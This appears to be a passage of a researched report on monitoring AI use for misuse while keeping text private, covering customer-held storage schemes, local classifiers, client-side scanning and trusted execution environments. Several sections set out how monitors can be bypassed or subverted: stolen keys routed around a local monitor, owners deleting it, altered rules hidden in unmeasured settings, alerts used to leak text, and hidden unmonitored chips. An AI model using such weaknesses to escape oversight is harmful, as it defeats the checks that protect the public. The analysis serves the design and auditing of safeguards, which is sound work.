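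Neither account describes how the provider keeps decrypted text inside the monitor, who can change the monitor's code, or how a customer could check which version is running. An engineer who can change the monitor might be able to make it copy text elsewhere, and the customer's key log would show the same permitted calls as before. Gogia considers verification, rather than feasibility, the hard part of OpenAI's design. Tetali's talk on OpenAI's privacy work lists trust boundaries as an open problem and discusses hardware attestation as one possible source of evidence.

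Customers can still check some things themselves. A bank that receives its alerts in full could notice if they shifted from cyberattacks to its employees' political opinions, which it could not do if only the provider saw the flags. But the bank would not notice a second, hidden rule whose results went only to the provider. Customers also cannot easily judge whether an alert follows the rules, because by early September neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe use. Neither had published an independent audit of its design by then.

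Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic does not use text from EFS to train models or classifiers. If Anthropic keeps this promise, membership inference attacks on its classifiers cannot expose these conversations. A customer can enforce the promise through its contract, but has no obvious way to find out if Anthropic breaks it.

### When the customer is the suspect

The most serious objection to these systems is that the customer who receives the alert may be responsible for the misuse. How much this matters depends on each party's role.

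When a thief uses a stolen key, the customer is a victim and has good reason to investigate. An employer usually wants to know about an employee's misuse too, although the person reading the alert may be the employee's manager or friend. The employer may also prefer not to create a written record of conduct that could expose it to a lawsuit. A software firm that resells access to a model has a stronger conflict of interest, because the alert may concern one of its paying customers. If criminals set up the company, the alert only lets them know that they have been detected.

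OpenAI can answer part of this objection because it sees the category and severity of each alert and can act without the customer's agreement. But it has little evidence to act on. An alert labelled as a severe cyberattack could come from a criminal or from a bank testing its own defences with permission. OpenAI can suspend the account based on the alert alone, believe the customer's explanation, or ask to see the text. Even innocent customers may find it hard to share the text. A law firm, for example, might need its client's consent before it could show OpenAI the conversation that would clear it.

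Anthropic's powers are less clear. Its announcement describes alerts that go directly to the customer and does not mention Anthropic receiving a copy. Under older ZDR agreements, Anthropic kept its classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, so it may do something similar here. When Amazon or Google runs the monitor, it is also unclear which company would suspend a customer that ignored the alerts.

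Screening customers in advance helps against criminal front companies, but much less against an employee of a reputable bank. OpenAI can go further by imposing Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged text from a suspicious customer. However, it has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a wrongdoer time to stop or move elsewhere.

A dishonest customer could also interfere with the evidence by deleting records or making them unreadable, since it owns the storage and controls the key. OpenAI's index might show that a record was missing, and OpenAI could treat that as grounds for suspension, but the index would not show what the record contained.

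The other main reply is that many customers can review the text better than the provider can. Anthropic argues that banks and law firms already have staff with the training and clearance to read it, and that companies have long monitored their own employees for insider threats. An internal reviewer also knows whether the bank had authorised a security test, while an outsider might have to guess. This argument is a good one when applied to the firms that helped design EFS, which included every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

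The argument is weaker for everyone else. Help Net Security described the firms Anthropic consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers, and noted that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A ten-person start-up may have nobody who can tell an attack from a software test. Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's system, which he thinks moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it. He also cautioned that PSP is not a full forensic record. The investigators in the bank example may find only two or three saved requests from a much longer series, unless the bank keeps its own logs.

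Neither company's announcement provides for an independent reviewer who could read the text when the provider and the customer disagree. Such a reviewer would be most useful when the customer is a reseller or a small firm, since these customers are the most likely to have a conflict of interest or lack expertise. However, the reviewer would also be another party with access to private text.

### The missing detection rates

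The announcements of PSP and EFS include no figures for how much misuse the systems catch or how often they raise false alarms. Convective and Pogorelec report none either. The closest public evidence is the simulation by Brown and colleagues, in which grouping similar requests produced a modest improvement.

That simulation's results may not apply well to text stored by customers. In the simulation, the monitor could compare requests from all accounts, whereas PSP and EFS spread the text across separate stores with separate keys. Both companies say they can detect patterns across accounts, but don't specify whether this includes accounts at different customers. An attacker who used stolen keys from five companies might leave only a few weak signs in each store.

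Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its rolling window. Anthropic also has not explained why 30 days is the right period to keep the text. A monitor that relied only on the stored text could not connect two requests made six weeks apart.

Anthropic's decisions are mixed evidence of how much this monitoring adds. In August, it wrote in its risk report that keeping the text was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as Axios reported. From 1 September, however, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without storage until EFS was ready. EFS was not ready for even the first of them until nearly three months later. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, or that it would lose too many of them if it made them wait.

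Without a false alarm rate, customers can't estimate how much work they are taking on. If a bank's employees have 300,000 conversations a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the bank's security team will have 300 false alarms to clear each month, or 3,000 if the rate is 1%.

The providers may not know these rates well either. When Anthropic's own reviewers read flagged text, they could see which alerts were mistaken and correct the classifier. Under the new arrangement, the provider learns which alerts were mistaken only if the customer reports it. Providers could still measure how many attacks their monitors catch by staging some from test accounts, and they could ask a group of customers to count false alarms.

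## Running the monitor on the user's or customer's own machines

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer systems leave the text with the customer, but the provider's software still reads it. A customer can avoid this by running the detection software on machines it controls. The text then stays on those machines, and no outside party has to read it to look for misuse.

Local monitoring takes two forms, which differ mainly in who gets the results. A bank, for example, can run a classifier on its own servers, choose what it looks for and keep the alerts. In client-side scanning, a phone maker or messaging company can put a check on people's own devices that examines content before it is encrypted or sent and reports matches to someone else. The public debate about client-side scanning is much older than the one about local monitors for AI.

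If the bank's employees use a model that OpenAI or Anthropic hosts, the provider still receives every request. A local monitor removes only one reason for the provider to scan or store the text. The conversation stays inside the bank only if the bank also runs the AI model itself.

### A classifier on the bank's own servers

The bank would probably start with an open-weight classifier, whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested one from Nvidia with 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them generally needs more memory to run.

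*AprielGuard* (2025) explains that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so its user has to write one. This could suit a bank, because its policy could allow approved security testers to ask about weaknesses in a supplier's software but flag the same questions from anyone else.

Published scores for the model therefore depend partly on the policy that the evaluators wrote. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 71.5% and 90.8% on seven tests of judging AI responses, with an average of 81.8%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches:

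F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A classifier that scores 81.8% could still send the bank's security team many false alarms. If half the examples in a test are harmful, and precision and recall are both 81.8%, the classifier wrongly flags about 18% of the harmless examples. At that rate, a bank with 300,000 harmless conversations a month would get about 55,000 false alarms. Ordinary office conversations are probably easier to judge than test examples, so the real number should be much lower, but the bank would have to measure it on its own traffic.

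Unsafe instructions seem to be harder to detect in professional work. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify such instructions to AI agents doing professional tasks. Overall detection accuracy was 50.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard, even with a policy written for the test, and 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, a smaller classifier with fixed categories. *SafePro* attributes the gap to the custom policy and explicit reasoning, and concludes that both classifiers lacked knowledge of the professions involved. That is a serious weakness for a bank that wants to monitor agents doing its specialised work.

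Training a classifier on the bank's own examples might help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that six downloadable classifiers performed inconsistently across tasks without further training. But one bank may have only a handful of confirmed attacks to train on, while a large provider sees attacks on all its customers.

Hardware is less of an obstacle. OpenAI designed the 20-billion-parameter model to fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and the 120-billion-parameter model to fit on a single 80 GB data-centre card. Smaller models run on less. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports that a compressed general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters took up 5.6 GB and answered a request in 4.7 seconds on average, on a workstation with 16 GB of memory and an 8 GB graphics card. At that speed, a machine handling one request at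 a time would get through about 18,000 a day. This might be enough for a small firm, and a large bank can afford data-centre cards that handle many requests at once.

### What the bank's monitor would miss

A monitor on the bank's servers covers only the traffic that passes through them. If a thief steals the bank's access key for Claude and uses it from outside the bank's network, the requests go straight to Anthropic, bypassing the monitor. The bank could reduce this risk if Anthropic lets it restrict the key to the bank's own network addresses. Without that restriction, local monitoring misses the use of stolen keys, which is one of the reasons Anthropic cites most often for monitoring.

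The monitor also can't group the bank's requests with similar ones from other companies, whereas the monitor that Brown and colleagues built grouped requests across accounts. Companies could share their alerts, but they would still miss an attack that raised no alert at any of them.

An organisation that owns the monitor can switch it off. This matters little when a bank wants to catch a careless agent or a dishonest trader, although the bank should keep IT staff who might help the trader from changing the settings. But a criminal front company has no reason to run a monitor at all. A provider therefore can't rely on customers' local monitors to protect the public unless it can confirm that they are running.

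### Where prompts stay behind on a local machine

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of keeping prompts private and rated running the model locally as "perfect" for privacy, because nothing leaves the device. In September 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether prompts stay confidential on a local machine and found that they often don't.

The team studied llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, three popular programs for running AI models on personal computers. They put a random identifier into each prompt and searched the computer's memory and files for that identifier. They also checked whether the programs made outside network connections, and whether one user of a shared server could access another's text.

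After each answer, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt were still in memory. After 12 users took turns on the same server, the team could recover prompts from 11 of them. The software copies a prompt several times while processing it and doesn't reliably erase the copies. A patch that erased some of them cut the total from 110 to 78, but the team could still recover prompts from 11 users. Moving part of the computation to a graphics card didn't solve the problem either.

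LM Studio's default settings also wrote prompts to a readable log file, where the team found them days later. After turning off that logging and restarting the program, the team found no more prompts in the files it searched. It found none in Ollama's files. Neither program appeared to send prompts anywhere. Ollama attempted no outside connections in 205 monitored sessions, and a similar test of LM Studio found no outgoing prompts.

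The most serious flaw affected llama.cpp servers that had several users and used an optional feature for saving conversations. The server checked that a user had a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that user. One user could load another's conversation in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. Response times also revealed whether somebody had already sent a prompt with a particular beginning. This kind of leak, through a by-product of the computation, is called a side channel.

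None of this required costly equipment. For the memory and log findings, Ibrahim and colleagues assume a malicious program running under the user's own account. For the attacks on a shared server, they assume the attacker has a valid key to it. They reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers but don't say how the maintainers replied.

The memory findings are fairly minor for someone with a chatbot on a home computer, since a malicious program with that much access can often read personal files anyway. They matter more for a bank that sends every employee's conversations through one monitoring server. That server becomes a valuable target, and the bank can't assume the server erases each conversation after checking it. The bank would need to turn off unnecessary logs, keep departments' data separate and restrict who can reach the machine. Many people don't restrict access. In July 2026,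 the team counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

The study covered consumer software, and a bank might use something better. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that local processing alone protects the text. Keeping the text on the bank's own machines removes the risk from an outside provider, but not the risk from the bank's software, its administrators or intruders.

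### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

Client-side scanning began with detecting known images of child abuse, a narrower task than judging conversations. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from confirmed abuse images. The databases don't need to contain the images themselves. Software computes the hash of a new image and looks for it in the database. Many companies already do this on their own servers with files they can read.

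In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would do part of this work. The phone would compute a hash of each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with a list stored on the phone. A cryptographic matching method would hide the result from the phone's owner and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. An Apple employee would then look at the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the account to the US clearing house for such cases. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

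Within two weeks, researchers using ordinary computers and no special access had found Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, in released iPhone software and had produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that this version of NeuralHash was not final, and that a second, separate hash on its servers would catch artificial matches before an employee saw them.

The collisions showed that a match alone was weak evidence if somebody was trying to cause one, so the system needed people to look at private photos, which is the exposure that on-device checking was supposed to minimise. The collisions didn't prove that the whole system would accuse innocent people, because a false accusation would also have to get past the threshold, the second hash and the human reviewer.

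Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, its privacy chief, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content could open the door to bulk surveillance. Apple had dismissed much the same warning when it announced the plan.

### Could somebody widen the list?

The best-known statement of that warning is *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists, including several pioneers of modern cryptography, published in October 2021. They argued that a scanner is limited by policy, because the software will search for whatever is on its list. The list consists of hashes, which don't reveal the images they came from, so if a government forced a company to add a protest poster or a leaked document, the phone's owner would see only a routine update.

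Abelson and colleagues also objected to where the scanner runs. A company that scans its own servers can examine only what people upload, but a phone also holds photos, notes and messages that its owner never meant to send. Apple promised to check only photos bound for iCloud, but the researchers replied that a software update could remove that restriction. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises their view that on-device scanning is bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

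Apple had anticipated part of this objection. It planned to use only hashes that at least two child-protection organisations in different countries had supplied, so no single government could add one through its own national organisation. Every phone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so people could check they had the standard one. Apple also said it would refuse government demands to add anything other than child sexual abuse material, and that its reviewers would notice if other images were matched.

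These safeguards would have made secret changes harder. The published fingerprint would have exposed an attempt to give one dissident a different list, but it couldn't show what was on the list everybody shared. People would still have had to trust the organisations that supplied the hashes and a company that has to obey the law in every country where it sells phones.

In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, defended client-side scanning. They argued that engineers could make it safe in many situations, and that critics should assess specific designs instead of rejecting the idea altogether. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, says the technology for matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of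 privacy. Supporters also argue that a match can help the police find a child in the pictures or stop an image from spreading further.

The IWF is right that hash matching reveals very little about photos that don't match. This answers the worry about confidentiality, but *Bugs in Our Pockets* is mostly about honesty, which depends on what else might be on the list of hashes.

### The EU's temporary exemption and its permanent law

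The European Union has been debating the same question since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse regulation that critics call Chat Control. The original draft would have covered encrypted messages through client-side scanning. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected that part, and that the member states did too after years of negotiation.

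A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules has allowed messaging and email companies to scan voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that in March 2026 members voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption, which lapsed on 3 April. The EU adopted a replacement in July, which runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the replacement doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

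The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), sets out conditions that would also be useful for AI monitoring. In its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, legislators accept that even voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy. They say companies should use the least intrusive technology available, give people a way to complain, and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. Companies should also publish the number of cases they found, the number of complaints and their error rates every year. OpenAI and Anthropic published no comparable figures when they announced their systems for customer-held text.

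By 2 December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on the permanent law. They were due to meet again on 8 December. Ireland leads the talks because it holds the EU's rotating presidency. The main dispute is about whom companies may scan. Parliament wants searches only of specific users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. At least nine countries want to let companies also look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Detecting either would require software that judges unfamiliar content, since a list of hashes can only match content that has already been identified.

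Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted content. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a document leaked on 1 December shows the Irish presidency has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this change, if adopted, could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Parliament has made the protection of encrypted messages a condition of the talks.

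O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF, which supports the law, told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk unless the two sides agree "without delay". If they don't, the temporary exemption will still apply until April 2028.

### An AI monitor on the user's device

The EU's rules concern messages between people, but a company could build a similar check into a chatbot app or a program for running AI models at home. This would be harder than what Apple planned, which was to detect copies of known images on its phones. There is no comparable list of forbidden requests to an AI model, because people can word the same request in many different ways. The device would need a classifier, which would make some errors.

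A classifier's scope is also harder to check than a list's. A child-protection organisation can look at the image behind every hash it supplies, but nobody can test a classifier on every possible message. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, helps somewhat because anyone who has the policy can read it. But publishing the full policy would also show attackers what to avoid, so a company might prefer to keep it hidden, even on the user's own device.

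People could also get around the check. Apple's plan let anyone avoid scanning by turning off iCloud Photos, and someone who runs an open-weight AI model on their own computer can delete the monitor. A local monitor that its owner fully controls can therefore protect the owner, but not other people from the owner. To prevent owners from removing the monitor, the manufacturer would have to lock the computer against them, which would leave them less able to inspect the monitor or stop it if it began scanning for something else.

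If a monitor is supposed to report nothing, the machine's owner can check this by watching the network for outgoing connections, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with Ollama. Checking gets much harder once the monitor has permission to send encrypted reports to a company. The owner could see when a report was sent and how large it was, and might become suspicious if it was as long as a whole conversation. But a one-word alert for "biological weapons" and a one-word alert for "opposition supporter" could look exactly the same to the owner.

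## Monitoring inside trusted execution environments

Someone has to check a monitor's code to find out what its encrypted alerts actually report, and that code often runs on the provider's machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It can also produce a signed statement of which code it is running. A provider could put its safety monitor in a TEE, where its staff can't read the monitored text or secretly change the monitor's rules.

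Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models inside trusted execution environments. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends the protection to whole conversations with its chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls it the biggest structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years.

### How a TEE handles a request

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) protected one small program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. For example, a bank could send a question to a provider that runs both its model and its monitor inside such a machine.

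1. **Isolation and encryption.** The processor keeps other software out of the TEE's memory and encrypts the data there with a key that stays inside the processor. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, but can still see which parts of memory the TEE uses and when.
2. **Measurement.** As the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash of the code it loads. This fingerprint is called the measurement, and any change to the code produces a different one.
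3. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and its own firmware version. The signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. **The client's check.** The bank's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the measurement against a value it trusts. The report must also include a random number that the bank has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
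5. **The key.** The TEE generates a pair of keys and puts a hash of the public one in the signed report. After the check, the bank's software uses the public key to encrypt the question so that only this TEE can read it.
6. **Processing.** Software inside the TEE decrypts the question. The model and the monitor then work on plaintext.
7. **Output.** The TEE encrypts the answer for the bank and releases anything else its code permits, such as a safety signal. It then erases the question.

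*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, explains why step 5 needs the hash. Without it, someone between the bank and the TEE could pass on the genuine report with a different key and then read everything the bank sent.

Software loads in stages, and each stage adds to the measurement. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the component loaded at stage *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values, then

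*m<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*m<sub>i−1</sub>* ‖ *H*(*c<sub>i</sub>*)).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change at any stage alters the final measurement.

### One changed rule

Suppose an auditor has read the provider's monitor, including a file with the rule "flag requests for help in making a biological weapon". The measurement of this version begins with 4f9a. The bank sets its software to accept only that measurement.

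An engineer at the provider adds "or messages that support the opposition party" to the rule and restarts the TEE. The new measurement begins with c07d. The processor signs it as it signed the old one, because it doesn't evaluate the rule. The bank's software accepts only the old measurement, which begins with 4f9a, so it stops before sending any text. The bank's employees see an error message, and the bank asks the provider what has changed.

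The same thing would happen if the engineer had only corrected a spelling mistake. Every harmless update would cut the bank off until the auditor approved it.

Meta's system avoids these interruptions by accepting more than one version of the software. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026), the app checks that the internet company Cloudflare has logged the software's fingerprint, and it accepts any logged version that has not expired or been revoked. Meta also records the thresholds for its "integrity checks" in this log. If Meta changed a threshold, it would have to record the new version, but the app would keep sending messages. Someone outside Meta would have to notice the entry and ask about it. They would also have to trust Cloudflare's records, because the log lacks the mathematical structure that some public ledgers use to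 expose later alterations.

### The code behind the fingerprint

A fingerprint is of little use unless someone can inspect the code it identifies. The auditor in the example knew which program 4f9a identified. Without that knowledge, the bank could only tell that the provider was running the same unknown program as yesterday.

The measurement also has to cover everything that affects the monitor. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in its system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the software read some of its settings after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code inside the TEE, and the app would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain. If the provider in the example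 had kept its monitoring rule in settings like these, it could have changed the rule, and the bank would still have seen 4f9a and sent its data.

A measurement taken at launch doesn't prove that the software stays the same. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the operating system inside a running TEE could replace files. Designers therefore remove whatever the TEE doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

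Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs that run in its TEEs, but keeps the AI models and their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) private. Outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but can't read it. This would be a serious gap for a monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes its whole policy as text in its prompt.

Meta is more open about a different monitor, which detects scams on WhatsApp users' own phones. Meta records every version of that model on a public ledger before deploying it. It also publishes the model's weights so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams. Scammers can presumably test their messages against the published model, so a company might be less willing to publish the weights of a monitor that looks for biological weapons.

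### Protecting the text and the model together

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a fuller design for three parties that don't trust one another: the customer, the AI company that owns the model, and the cloud company that hosts it. The customer wants to hide its text from the other two, and the AI company wants to hide its model's weights and structure.

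The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its code. The AI company stores its weights encrypted. When the TEE starts, it sends its attestation to a key management service, which checks the attestation and returns the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open. The customer's text can reach the TEE in a similar way.

Anyone who can change the key service's policy can get around this protection. If the AI company uses the cloud company's key service, a thief who takes over the AI company's administrator account could add a permission and decrypt the weights outside the TEE. The AI company could run its own service, but a secure one is hard to build. It could also put the key service inside a TEE so that the key never leaves. The research organisation RAND recommends this for models so dangerous that states might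 try to steal them. The key service must also stop giving the key to old versions of the loader with known flaws, or an attacker could run one to obtain the key.

The three parties must also be sure that the running program matches the code they read. If only the AI company compiles the code, the others can't rule out that the company has added a way to copy prompts. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, so each party can compile it and compare results. Alternatively, the parties can analyse the compiled program or use one that an independent group has built and checked.

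*Confidential Inference Systems* doesn't discuss safety monitors, but its design could solve a problem with the arrangements that OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers use. When a bank stores its own text, its key log doesn't record what the provider's software does after using the key. If the bank set its key service to release the key only to a TEE with an approved measurement, it would know which code had received the text.

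The design could also make local monitors more useful to providers. A bank could run the provider's classifier in a TEE on its own servers. The bank's text would stay on those servers, the classifier's weights would stay secret, and the provider could use the attestation to check that the monitor was running. The provider would still have to refuse requests that had bypassed the monitor. The bank would also have physical access to the machine, which makes some hardware attacks easier.

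### Where the classifier sits and what it may release

A classifier needs plaintext, so it has to run inside a TEE. It can share the main model's TEE or run in a separate one, with an encrypted connection between the two. Meta's system can use several models in separate TEEs. The amount of traffic to or from a classifier could reveal its verdict, so Meta designed the system to hide that from its own staff.

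In Meta's system, the classifier affects only the answer the user receives. Christakis and Swire explain that a refusal comes either from the main model or from a classifier, and the TEE encrypts it like any other answer. Meta doesn't learn what the user asked or that the system refused. Its staff can read a message only if the user reports it.

This can stop the model from helping with an attack, but it doesn't let Meta investigate the attacker. Christakis and Swire add that classifiers in a TEE will miss the same things as classifiers elsewhere, including ambiguous requests and new ways of evading safeguards.

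The monitor also can't connect separate conversations. Meta's TEEs keep nothing after a request, so the phone resends the conversation's earlier messages each time. Meta's monitor would therefore treat the two questions in OpenAI's cyberattack example as unrelated. It also can't easily link them to one person, because the system hides users' identities from the TEE.

A provider that wanted to act on misuse could let the TEE release safety alerts. If the code allowed 16 categories and four levels of severity, there would be 64 possible alerts, each carrying at most log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. An alert that small can't contain a conversation, although a category such as "opposition supporter" would still be sensitive. The code would also have to limit the number of alerts, because a dishonest provider could use a long series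 of them to spell out a text. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged text to a second private system that decides what to do, so that no person has to read it at that stage either.

Information can also leave the trusted execution environment through ordinary technical logs. Meta exports a text log entry only if it matches an approved pattern, and the list of patterns is part of the measured software. Meta exports numerical counters without further filtering because it considers them free of user data. If Meta kept a counter of refusals in each category, it could notice a rise in some kind of misuse without identifying anyone.

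Web search releases far more text. When the chatbot needs current information, the TEE sends a search query in plaintext to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so up to 500 readable characters can leave the TEE per prompt. The queries don't include the user's identity, and users can see them or turn search off.

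### Apple, Google and Meta compared

*OpenPcc* examines Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, along with the Anthropic paper and three academic systems. It doesn't cover Meta.

Its main criticism of Apple is that the company runs the service, makes the chips and itself operates the authority that certifies them. If an insider compromised that authority, customers would have no independent evidence of it. Apple publishes the software images that run in its data centres, so outsiders can examine them, but it has not published all of the source code or the build process, so they can't rebuild the software and compare. Other companies can't adopt the design because it needs Apple's hardware.

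*OpenPcc* makes the same point about Google, which controls both its AI chips and their certification. It also found that Google had published neither the source code nor the finished programs. Google has released a summary of an outside audit, but other researchers can't check the work from a summary. Anthropic's paper also does poorly because it describes a general design and has no code to inspect.

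The scores in *OpenPcc*'s summary table are less reliable than its text. The table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but the text contradicts this. It gives Anthropic no credit for attestation, although Anthropic's design provides it according to the text. *OpenPcc* gives its own system full marks on all seven criteria, but the prototype reveals users' internet addresses and lacks a reproducible build. The prototype also accepts processors with out-of-date firmware, whereas WhatsApp requires a minimum version.

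Meta relies on AMD and Nvidia to vouch for its hardware, which avoids the problem of a company certifying itself. Outside firms have also reviewed Meta's system. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that a second firm, NCC Group, found another 21.

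The review by NCC Group (2025) covered Meta's "Output Guard" model, which checks summaries written by another model. The review also covered both models' prompts, so outside specialists have read instructions that the public can't see. But both reviews date from August 2025, when the system summarised messages and helped people write them. Meta has since extended it to full conversations.

| | Can outsiders read the code? | Who has inspected it? | How does it monitor abuse? |
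|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | They can examine the software images, but only some of the source code | Anyone can inspect the published images | *OpenPcc* doesn't cover this |
| Google Private AI Compute | No, according to *OpenPcc* | An outside auditor, whose findings Google summarised | *OpenPcc* doesn't cover this |
| Meta Private Processing | Eligible researchers can examine programs, but not models or prompts | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | Classifiers in the TEE can cause a refusal, and Meta doesn't see the result |

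None of *OpenPcc*'s seven criteria concerns misuse. A private AI service could satisfy all of them without running a safety monitor.

### How much slower a TEE is

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the trusted execution environment has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode, with its own attestation, that encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the main processor. The GPU still computes on plaintext, so most of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out.

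*OpenPcc* measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 model. The median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.7%, and the model produced words 3.8% more slowly after that. In the worst case, when the model handled a single short prompt, the delay before the first word rose by 29%.

Attestation took about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result. If it sends *N* requests before checking again, the average cost in milliseconds is about

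2,032/*N* + 1.5.

That averages 22 milliseconds per request over 100 requests and 3.5 milliseconds over 1,000. The prototype reuses a result for up to five minutes, so the client may rely on evidence that is up to five minutes old.

Running inside a trusted execution environment slows small models much more than large ones. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested three models on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. With the number of simultaneous requests typical of a chat service, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower and one with 8 billion about 4.6% slower. Averaged over a wider range of loads, the slowdown was 22% for the smallest model and 0.3% for one with 32 billion parameters. Larger models spend more of their time calculating, so encrypting data slows them proportionally less.

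Safety classifiers are often small, so a TEE may slow the monitor by a larger percentage than it slows the model being monitored. The added delay would usually be short. If a small classifier normally takes 20 milliseconds, a 28.5% slowdown adds about 6 milliseconds.

Both tests used models that fit on one GPU, while the largest models need many. Meta acknowledges that H100-generation GPUs don't encrypt the fast links between them, and says it is looking at newer ones that do. *OpenPcc* leaves open how a single attestation should cover several machines. Biderman and colleagues used Microsoft's cloud, where part of the software was closed, so anyone using their demonstration still had to trust Microsoft.

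### Enforcing safety rules without reading chats

Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance programme, argues that governments can allow private AI and still prevent misuse. They could require providers to run software that sends every request through approved filters and records each run in a log that nobody can alter without detection. An inspector would read the code and, like the bank's software, check the attestations, but would not need to read anyone's chats. The same method could show whether a government was using AI for surveillance. Companies are already building much of this technology because customers want privacy, so regulators could build on existing work.

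This argument is convincing only for the machines that an inspector knows about. A provider could run one TEE with the approved monitor and another without it, and inspecting one would not reveal the other. The bank doesn't have this problem because it sends data only to a machine it has checked. An inspector has to account for every machine to know that every request passes through the filters.

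Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in the plan. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, a hidden 1% of the chips could do 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in the institute's proposed treaty on AI development. Inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic, or ask the operator to repeat randomly chosen work, but nobody has yet shown that these checks would find such a small share.

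The gap matters less for everyday monitoring for misuse than for a treaty between rival states. A large AI company has little to gain from secretly serving criminals, though it might exempt a favoured customer or forget to monitor some of its traffic.

Inspectors also have to trust the chip manufacturers. Anyone who controlled AMD's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for code that was not running. This risk may not worry a bank that wants to hide its text from its AI provider, but it would worry a government that must rely on chips from a rival country.

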